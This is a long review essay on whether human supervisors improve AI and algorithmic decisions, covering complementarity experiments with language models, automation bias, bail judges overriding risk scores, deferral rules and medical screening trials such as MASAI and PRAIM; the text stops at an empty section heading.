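Shi and colleagues first tried rules that chose between the human answer and the model's. One rule took the more confident answer. Another used the human answer when the model's confidence fell below a set level. A third used both confidence scores to predict which answer was right. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, scored on average 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever did better.

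Some rules helped. The best one for Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0% on the questions set aside for testing. A perfect referee would have reached 79.1% on those questions, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

Confidence was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. With Gemini, the rule that used both confidence scores chose the model's answer every time, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

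The rules failed most where a supervisor would be most useful. On dangerous household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule that compared confidence counted this as certainty, so it discarded 39 correct human refusals. A deferral rule based on confidence sends people the cases where the machine's confidence is low, so it tends to miss errors made with high confidence.

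#### Helping the raters

The other approach gave the raters help from a model before they answered. In one version, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggestions: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
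| Sonnet's suggestions: questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Help hardly changed the raters' overall accuracy, but they did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect referee could have improved accuracy by much less. An organisation that checked only its supervisors' overall accuracy could conclude that Gemini's help had made them better at their job, even though they were correcting fewer of the model's errors.

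This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people to them at random. On two collections, the scored models could search the web, but the versions that helped the raters could not. So the researchers did not always compare raters with the same answers the raters had seen as advice. Still, the drop was similar for both kinds of help.

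#### The earlier study

An earlier study from partly the same team, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, appeared in May. It used the small model GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception, and the model was much further ahead of its human partners:

| | Xu and colleagues, May | Shi and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|
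| Model | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Only the people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect referee | about 78% | 78.0% |

The best selection rule in the May study reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

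Xu and colleagues also gave people help, but only on the questions the model was least sure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised human accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where human accuracy rose 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, human accuracy rose 5.3 points, which could be chance, but it did not fall as it did for the raters in October. One possible reason is that the October raters also saw suggestions on questions where the model was confident and wrong.

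Splitting up the questions failed completely on deception. For a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote questions for people about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was the one thing they were supposed to check.

### A good record as a reason to accept a decision

Nobody can measure complementarity while making a decision, because that requires knowing the right answers. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that past complementarity is still valuable as evidence. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient cannot check a diagnosis that a doctor made with an AI system, but has a reason to accept it if the two together have repeatedly outperformed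 both the doctor and the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues write of justified acceptance because they consider "trust" in AI a disputed idea.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A team that always follows a perfect AI is reliable, though it can never beat the AI. Two poor judges can do better together than apart and still be wrong most of the time. The gain may also be too small to justify the extra hours, or an average improvement may hide worse results for one group of patients. They therefore want teams to report how large the gain is, how much extra work it takes, how stable it is, and how they train people and monitor results.

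A record of this kind also goes out of date. If the hospital updates the software, the new version may make mistakes on different cases, and the doctor's habits for overriding the old version may no longer suit the new one. And a good average record is weak evidence of performance on unusual cases, so a patient with a rare kind of scan has less reason to rely on it.

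## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which anybody sensible would overrule a formula. The formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it.

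Here premise 4, that the person can tell which cases the machine has got wrong, is plainly true. Meehl later pointed out that the case is easy because anyone can confirm that a leg is broken, and everyone knows that a broken leg will probably keep someone at home for the evening. Most reasons for making an exception are weaker. A parole officer may sense that a prisoner has changed, but nobody can confirm it or say how often prisoners who give that impression stay out of trouble. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions find too many, and spoil more of a formula's predictions than they correct.

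Meehl's 1954 book already contained some evidence for this. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces its account of a study by Melton, in which 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students. A formula used only a test score and the student's high school rank. The counsellors also had further test results and an interview of up to an hour, yet 11 of the 14 were less accurate. When counsellors saw the formula's forecast before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. The formula did help the weakest forecasters, who caught up with the best once they could use it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern with AI seventy years later.

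Many researchers have since compared experts with formulas. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in between 33% and 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5%. In a large share of the studies, then, neither method was clearly better.

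These comparisons measure average performance, so a clinician could do worse than a formula on ordinary cases and still be right in every broken-leg case. To test premise 4, researchers have to look at what happens when people overrule the machine.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States. In each case, one of 62 judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and prior convictions, then recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

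Counting misconduct alone would not show whether these overrides were good, because a strict judge who releases only the safest-looking half of defendants will see little misconduct even with mediocre judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

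Some of those defendants had been in jail, so nobody knew what they would have done if released. The court's rota in effect assigned defendants at random to the judges working similar shifts, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, the most lenient judges released almost everyone, so their results roughly show how the whole group would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues refined this estimate by drawing a line through the judges' results and extending it to the point where a judge releases everyone.

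By this method, they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though with a standard error of 14 points, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The 90% estimate is firmer, because it hardly changed when the researchers counted only new arrests for violence or weighted offences by their cost to society. It is therefore unlikely that the judges did worse simply because they were concentrating on the worst crimes.

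The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Meehl had wondered whether a good clinician is consistently good or only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers. Angelova and colleagues checked this for judges by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After they allowed for noise, the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64, so much of the difference between judges persisted.

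The better judges were less likely to be former police officers, but they had no more years of experience than the others and overruled the algorithm no less often. Both groups responded in almost the same way to the facts the algorithm uses, so the difference in their performance probably came from facts it leaves out. To test this, the researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the algorithm's facts. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that considering other facts helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have done better by applying their own habits consistently.

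In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which had no detectable effect on misconduct.

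These comparisons of the two groups are less certain than the main result. Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as high-skill if the data left more than a 10% chance that the judge beat the algorithm, so the group probably includes some who did not. Still, the results fit Meehl's broken-leg example well, because a few judges did spot unusual facts that justified overriding the algorithm, while most saw such facts where there were none.

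Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a release is easier to defend if the algorithm supported it. Judges may therefore follow a machine, as well as overrule it, for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

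### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, demonstrated automation bias in a simple flight simulator. According to Aviation Today (2000), they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The students without the computer made fewer errors because they watched the instruments themselves.

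*Automation* reports an experiment that compared the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid did slightly better whenever it worked properly, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, although they may already have been more careful people. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. An investigator who relied on such accounts would conclude that the pilot had checked.

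*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, according to Health Imaging. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in less than 20% when it was wrong, Inside Precision Medicine reports. Radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience fell from 82% to 45.5%. These figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, which was probably somewhere in between.

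A later study recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the scans as clear. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time. The wrong suggestions therefore seem to have kept some readers from examining the evidence they needed to form their own opinion.

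*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes three ways people make a commission error, which means following a machine's wrong advice. They may skip some of the checks, find contradicting information and explain it away, or look at that information without taking it in.

Language models have a similar effect. In the October 2026 experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw a model's suggestions corrected far fewer of its errors than people who worked unaided.

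### Why better machines are harder to supervise

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people overruling a correct machine is now a larger problem than people following a faulty one, which was researchers' main worry for decades. It draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about highly reliable decision aids. The article suggests that people underestimate how accurate these aids are, and that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it. A radiologist who agrees with the software on every scan may feel they aren't doing their job.

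People who cannot tell a machine's good advice from its bad will trust it too much in some cases and too little in others. If they overrule it on a random tenth of cases, they will reject a tenth of its correct answers and leave nine-tenths of its errors in place. Urging them to be more sceptical would lead them to correct more errors but also to reject more correct answers.

Even a supervisor who can tell them apart fairly well becomes less useful as the machine improves. Suppose each case has two possible answers. Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of the machine's correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overrules. The supervisor reduces the number of errors only if

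*h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*).

The table shows what happens over 10,000 cases when the supervisor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers:

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Share of overrides that are right | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 350 fewer |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 75 more |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 415 more |
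| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% | 492 more |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row. If the machine errs on 1% of cases, the supervisor can wrongly overrule at most about 0.8% of its correct answers before they add more errors than they remove. The calculation treats every error as equally bad.

Real supervisors probably don't stay equally skilled. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses the operators of chemical plants and other automated systems. A company installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If a machine errs once in a thousand cases and a supervisor checks a hundred cases a day, the supervisor will encounter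 an error about once every two working weeks.

Bainbridge also argued that operators lose their skill when they no longer do the work. They have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than usual. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would never have had that practice.

Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres may have become worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on their own after the centres introduced AI to help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some before its introduction and some after, as The Decoder reports. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.6 to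 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and most did worse without AI after its introduction, Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist. Romańczyk suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause, Rogelberg (2025) wrote in Fortune. But the study was observational, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment for age and sex missed. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI rather than how well they caught its mistakes. But the two are related, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma cannot notice that the software has missed it too.

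### What might help

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several studies of designs like this, including *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the 2021 study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made it harder for people to accept an AI's suggestion immediately, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were just shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least.

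Deciding before seeing the AI's answer preserves a person's own view but doesn't help them judge whose view is right. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data all decided first, and in four of the seven sets their final decisions were still less accurate than the AI alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy when a rule combines independent human and AI judgements than when a person receives the AI's answer as advice. Combining the judgements this way avoids automation bias, since the person never sees the AI's answer. But it takes as much of the person's time as working without AI, and the rule makes the final choice, so the person no longer supervises the AI.

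An organisation can also plant errors for people to catch. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags so that screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. There is some reason to expect this to work with AI, because Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that seeing an aid fail affected people's later behaviour more strongly than seeing it work well.

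Planted errors also let the organisation measure *h*, the share of errors that a supervisor catches. About 60 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points. The organisation has to measure *f* as well, because a supervisor who expects planted errors may become suspicious of everything. It can only plant the kinds of error it knows about, so a good score is weak evidence that the supervisor would catch errors caused by an undiscovered blind spot like KataGo's.

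Feedback on results is promising, though Berger and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing different experiments. The bail study shows how ordinary feedback can fail. A judge may learn that a released defendant has committed a crime, but never that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble. The feedback therefore pushes judges towards detention, and the weaker judges reacted most to a single dramatic case. One-sided feedback may also partly explain why experienced judges were no better than new ones.

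Full statistics on each judge's overrides would be fairer, but they take years to collect. The judges averaged about 610 cases each over nearly three and a half years, and Angelova and colleagues say the results for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show how well each one performed. A court that wanted to let only the best tenth of judges overrule the algorithm could not confidently identify them.

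The machine could also present evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that ready-made recommendations are a poor form of help when the AI may be wrong. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a system of this kind for airline pilots who may have to divert to another airport. It supports them throughout the flight without recommending an airport, so that they reason from the situation to a choice instead of looking for reasons to accept the computer's choice. The design might still allow recommendations in an emergency, when pilots would already have their own understanding of the situation.

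The evidence a machine shows can also steer people, because it is only a selection. A radiologist who looks only at the regions the software has marked will miss a cancer in an unmarked one. This is an omission error, a form of automation bias that can occur even when the machine makes no recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes the effects of decision support on reliance and performance as mixed and inconsistent across studies. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) propose tools that slow people down by prompting them to question the machine's advice. They argue mainly that people in high-stakes work have an ethical duty to use their own judgement, and they do not show that the tools would improve decisions.

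### Which errors a supervisor can catch

Whether premise 4 holds depends on why the person might know better than the machine. The evidence for it is strongest when the person knows a relevant fact that the machine lacks. But most of the bail judges also had facts that the algorithm did not use, and they gave weight to the wrong ones. If a typical supervisor looks at the same information as a machine that is rarely wrong, more of their overrides will probably do harm than good, which would make premise 4 false for them.

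An organisation could respond by letting people override the machine only when they know a fact it did not have. A bail judge would then have to name the fact, and the court could later check whether facts of that kind predict misconduct. This would prevent many mistaken overrides, but it would also stop people from correcting a blind spot such as KataGo's, where the beginner who sees the danger has no more information than the program but understands the board better.

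A less drastic rule would let the supervisor raise a doubt but leave someone else to settle it. If a radiologist disagrees with the software but has no outside fact to support the disagreement, the clinic could send the scan to a second radiologist who has seen neither opinion. Checking a mistaken doubt would usually take only a few minutes, and the clinic would still have a chance to catch a real blind spot in the software.

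## Ways of sharing a decision, tested in medicine

Sending a disputed scan to a second radiologist is one of several ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine. The arrangement determines which cases the person sees and whose opinion prevails when the two disagree. Researchers have tested five main arrangements in medicine:

| Arrangement | How it works | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
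| Advice | The machine makes a suggestion and the person decides | The person |
| Deferral | The machine decides the clear cases and passes on the rest | The machine on clear cases, the person on the others |
| Independent opinions | Both judge every case separately | A third party, when they disagree |
| Safety net | The person decides, and the machine warns if it disagrees | The person |
| Audit | The machine decides, and people check a sample afterwards | The machine, for the cases already decided |

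Hospitals often combine these ways of sharing a decision. The EDITH trial, for example, tests both a safety net and a partial form of deferral, in which the software determines how many experts read a scan but never clears one by itself.

### When a machine should pass a case on

In a deferral system, the machine should pass a case on when its estimated chance of error exceeds the person's by more than the cost of asking:

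*m*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) > *c*.

Here *m*(*x*) is the machine's estimated chance of error on case *x*, *p*(*x*) is the person's, and *c* is the person's time, expressed as an equivalent number of errors. The expected loss is *m*(*x*) if the machine decides the case and *p*(*x*) + *c* if the person does. The rule picks the option with the smaller expected loss, treating all errors as equally harmful.

Suppose a clinic will accept up to 20 extra readings to prevent one error, so that *c* is 1/20, or five percentage points. Its software sorts 1,000 scans by how confident it is (the numbers are invented):

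| Software's confidence | Scans | Software's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Difference in points | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 1% | 4% | −3 | Software |
| Medium | 150 | 12% | 8% | +4 | Software |
| Low | 50 | 30% | 12% | +18 | Radiologist |

Working alone, the software would make 41 errors and the radiologist 50. Under the rule, the radiologist reads only the 50 low-confidence scans, and total errors fall to 32. The radiologist is also better on the medium-confidence scans, but would have to read 150 of them to prevent six errors. That is 25 readings per error prevented, more than the clinic will accept.

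The rule's weakness is that it relies on the machine's confidence, which is misplaced where the machine has a blind spot. Suppose the software's eight errors in the high-confidence group are all on one kind of scan, which it always misreads and a radiologist would usually read correctly. Its estimated error rate of 1% is accurate across the 800 scans, so a check of its confidence scores would find nothing wrong. But its error rate on those eight scans is 100%, and the rule still leaves them all to the software. KataGo was just as confident in games it was about to lose.

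Confidence scores can also mean something different when the software moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography software on new scans at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service. The new scans differed enough from the study's older scans that the software needed a new threshold. A hospital that kept the old threshold in a deferral system could pass on too many cases or too few.

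### Fewer radiologists for low-risk scans

The strongest evidence on any of these arrangements comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest, about 90% of the total according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A radiologist made the final decision on every scan.

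In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If the AI group had saved labour by missing tumours, many of them should have appeared later as interval cancers.

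| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 29% increase in cancers found at screening (95% interval 9% to 51%).

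The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI support and 93 without, and describes this as "fewer missed cancer cases". But the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

Radiologists with AI support found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm. Finding those would have led to needless treatment and raised the sensitivity figure, which counts every cancer that screening finds. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis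 or deaths from breast cancer.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez on other limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and radiologists of moderate to high experience. It also had no group in which the software read scans alone. MASAI is good evidence that software and one radiologist can replace two radiologists on most scans, but without such a group it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist adds to the software.

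### A machine that checks the radiologist

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, shows more about what the radiologist and the software each contribute. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Before anyone read the scans, the software tagged those it rated clearly unsuspicious as "normal". It also provided a safety net for scans it rated highly suspicious. If the radiologist judged one of these clear, the software then showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

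Two radiologists read every scan, and each chose whether to use the software. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one of them used it and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women recalled for further tests hardly differed.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the radiologists chose which software to use. Some of them read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software, then switched to their old software for the more suspicious ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. About 60% of the extra cancers found (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

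The software showed 2,233 warnings to radiologists who had judged a scan clear. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were also right.

Radiologists could also correct the software by recalling women whose scans it had tagged as normal. They did so 1,905 times in the AI group and found 20 cancers, or about one per hundred recalls. By comparison, more than a third of the recalls that followed a warning from the software led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists caught cancers that the software missed, as premise 3 requires, but they sent far more healthy women for further tests per cancer found.

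The tags may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or warning. By the published counts, they found cancer in 1.3 per 10,000 scans tagged normal when at least one reader used the AI software, and in 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. Automation bias could explain the gap, since readers saw the tag before they looked at the scan, but so could chance or the radiologists' choice of software.

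Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under true deferral, with the software clearing every normal-tagged scan by itself. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Cancer detection would have risen by 16.7% over standard reading, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading. Compared with the clinics' actual arrangement, deferral would have saved much work and spared some women needless tests, but missed a few more cancers. The calculation excludes any cancers in the normal-tagged scans that both the software and the radiologists missed.

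### Advice from a language model

In the best-known early trial of language models for diagnosis, doctors did little better with a model than without one. This was disappointing because a model can explain the diagnosis it suggests, which seems more helpful than a mark on a scan. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. According to Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

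*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the doctors with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that was not significant either. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which GPT-4 modestly improved how doctors managed patients' care. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which the form of the advice made a large difference. Neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved doctors' accuracy.

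Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised July 2026). They asked 101 US doctors to write treatment plans for six cases each, based on real requests from general doctors to specialists. In random order, each doctor handled two cases with ordinary reference works, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but even then they scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

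The doctors didn't use the model much. Those who used it at all averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and they often left good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding these suggestions would have made the doctors' plans better than both their original plans and the model's. But the calculation adds only suggestions that specialists had rated as appropriate, so it assumes that the doctors would have accepted every good suggestion and rejected every bad one.

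Training doctors to use AI doesn't ensure that they recognise bad suggestions. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers planted serious errors in a model's advice on three of six cases, and the doctors who received this advice reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered version.

A language model can also check clinicians' work and warn them of possible mistakes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in 2025 at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. For 52 of 103 officers, chosen at random, the electronic record system included a model that raised a red alert when something in a patient's record looked wrong or harmful.

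The officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within two weeks in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is consistent with a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

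An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered the officers' decision about how far to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. As with the treatment plans in the US trial, much of the possible gain was lost when people decided how to use the model's output.

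Sánchez contrasts these results with colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has compared the two kinds of advice on the same task, but the explanation also fits PRAIM's safety net, which showed the radiologist where to look.

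### Independent opinions

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists and AI software read the same breast scans without seeing each other's opinions, and doctors then met to discuss every scan that a radiologist or the software had flagged. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists and the software together found more cancers than two radiologists alone. That arrangement saves no labour. One radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval: 0% to 9% more), and the software alone found 2% fewer (95% interval: 7% fewer to 4% more).

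On these estimates, a radiologist added about 6% to the number of cancers the software found. Some increase is almost inevitable, because an extra reader can only add scans to the conference's list. The recall rate is a better test of whether the extra flags are worthwhile. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist working with the software made 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists did, so the pairing improved on standard practice in both cancer detection and recalls.

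A formula can replace the conference. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases for which doctors had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and had five language models produce lists for the same cases. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on how accurate that list's source had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the most points ranked first.

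To see why this helps, suppose two models and a doctor have equal weights. Each model ranks a different wrong diagnosis first and the right one second, while the doctor ranks the right one first. The right diagnosis gets 2 points, and each wrong one gets at most 1.5, even if the doctor ranks it second.

Groups that combined doctors and models did better than individual doctors, individual models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models' diagnoses were more similar to one another than to the doctors', especially when the models were wrong. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor.

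The gain was smallest for the best model. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and a current model would leave fewer errors for doctors to correct. The editors of the website that supplied the cases also chose them partly for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic. The result still contrasts sharply with that of Goh and colleagues' trial, in which doctors had to decide how to use GPT-4's advice. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the formula combined the opinions, so nobody had to recognise when the model was wrong.

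To save doctors' time, Zöller and colleagues suggest calling in another doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. But if the first doctor and the models confidently make the same mistake, no other doctor reviews the case.

### Checking a sample afterwards

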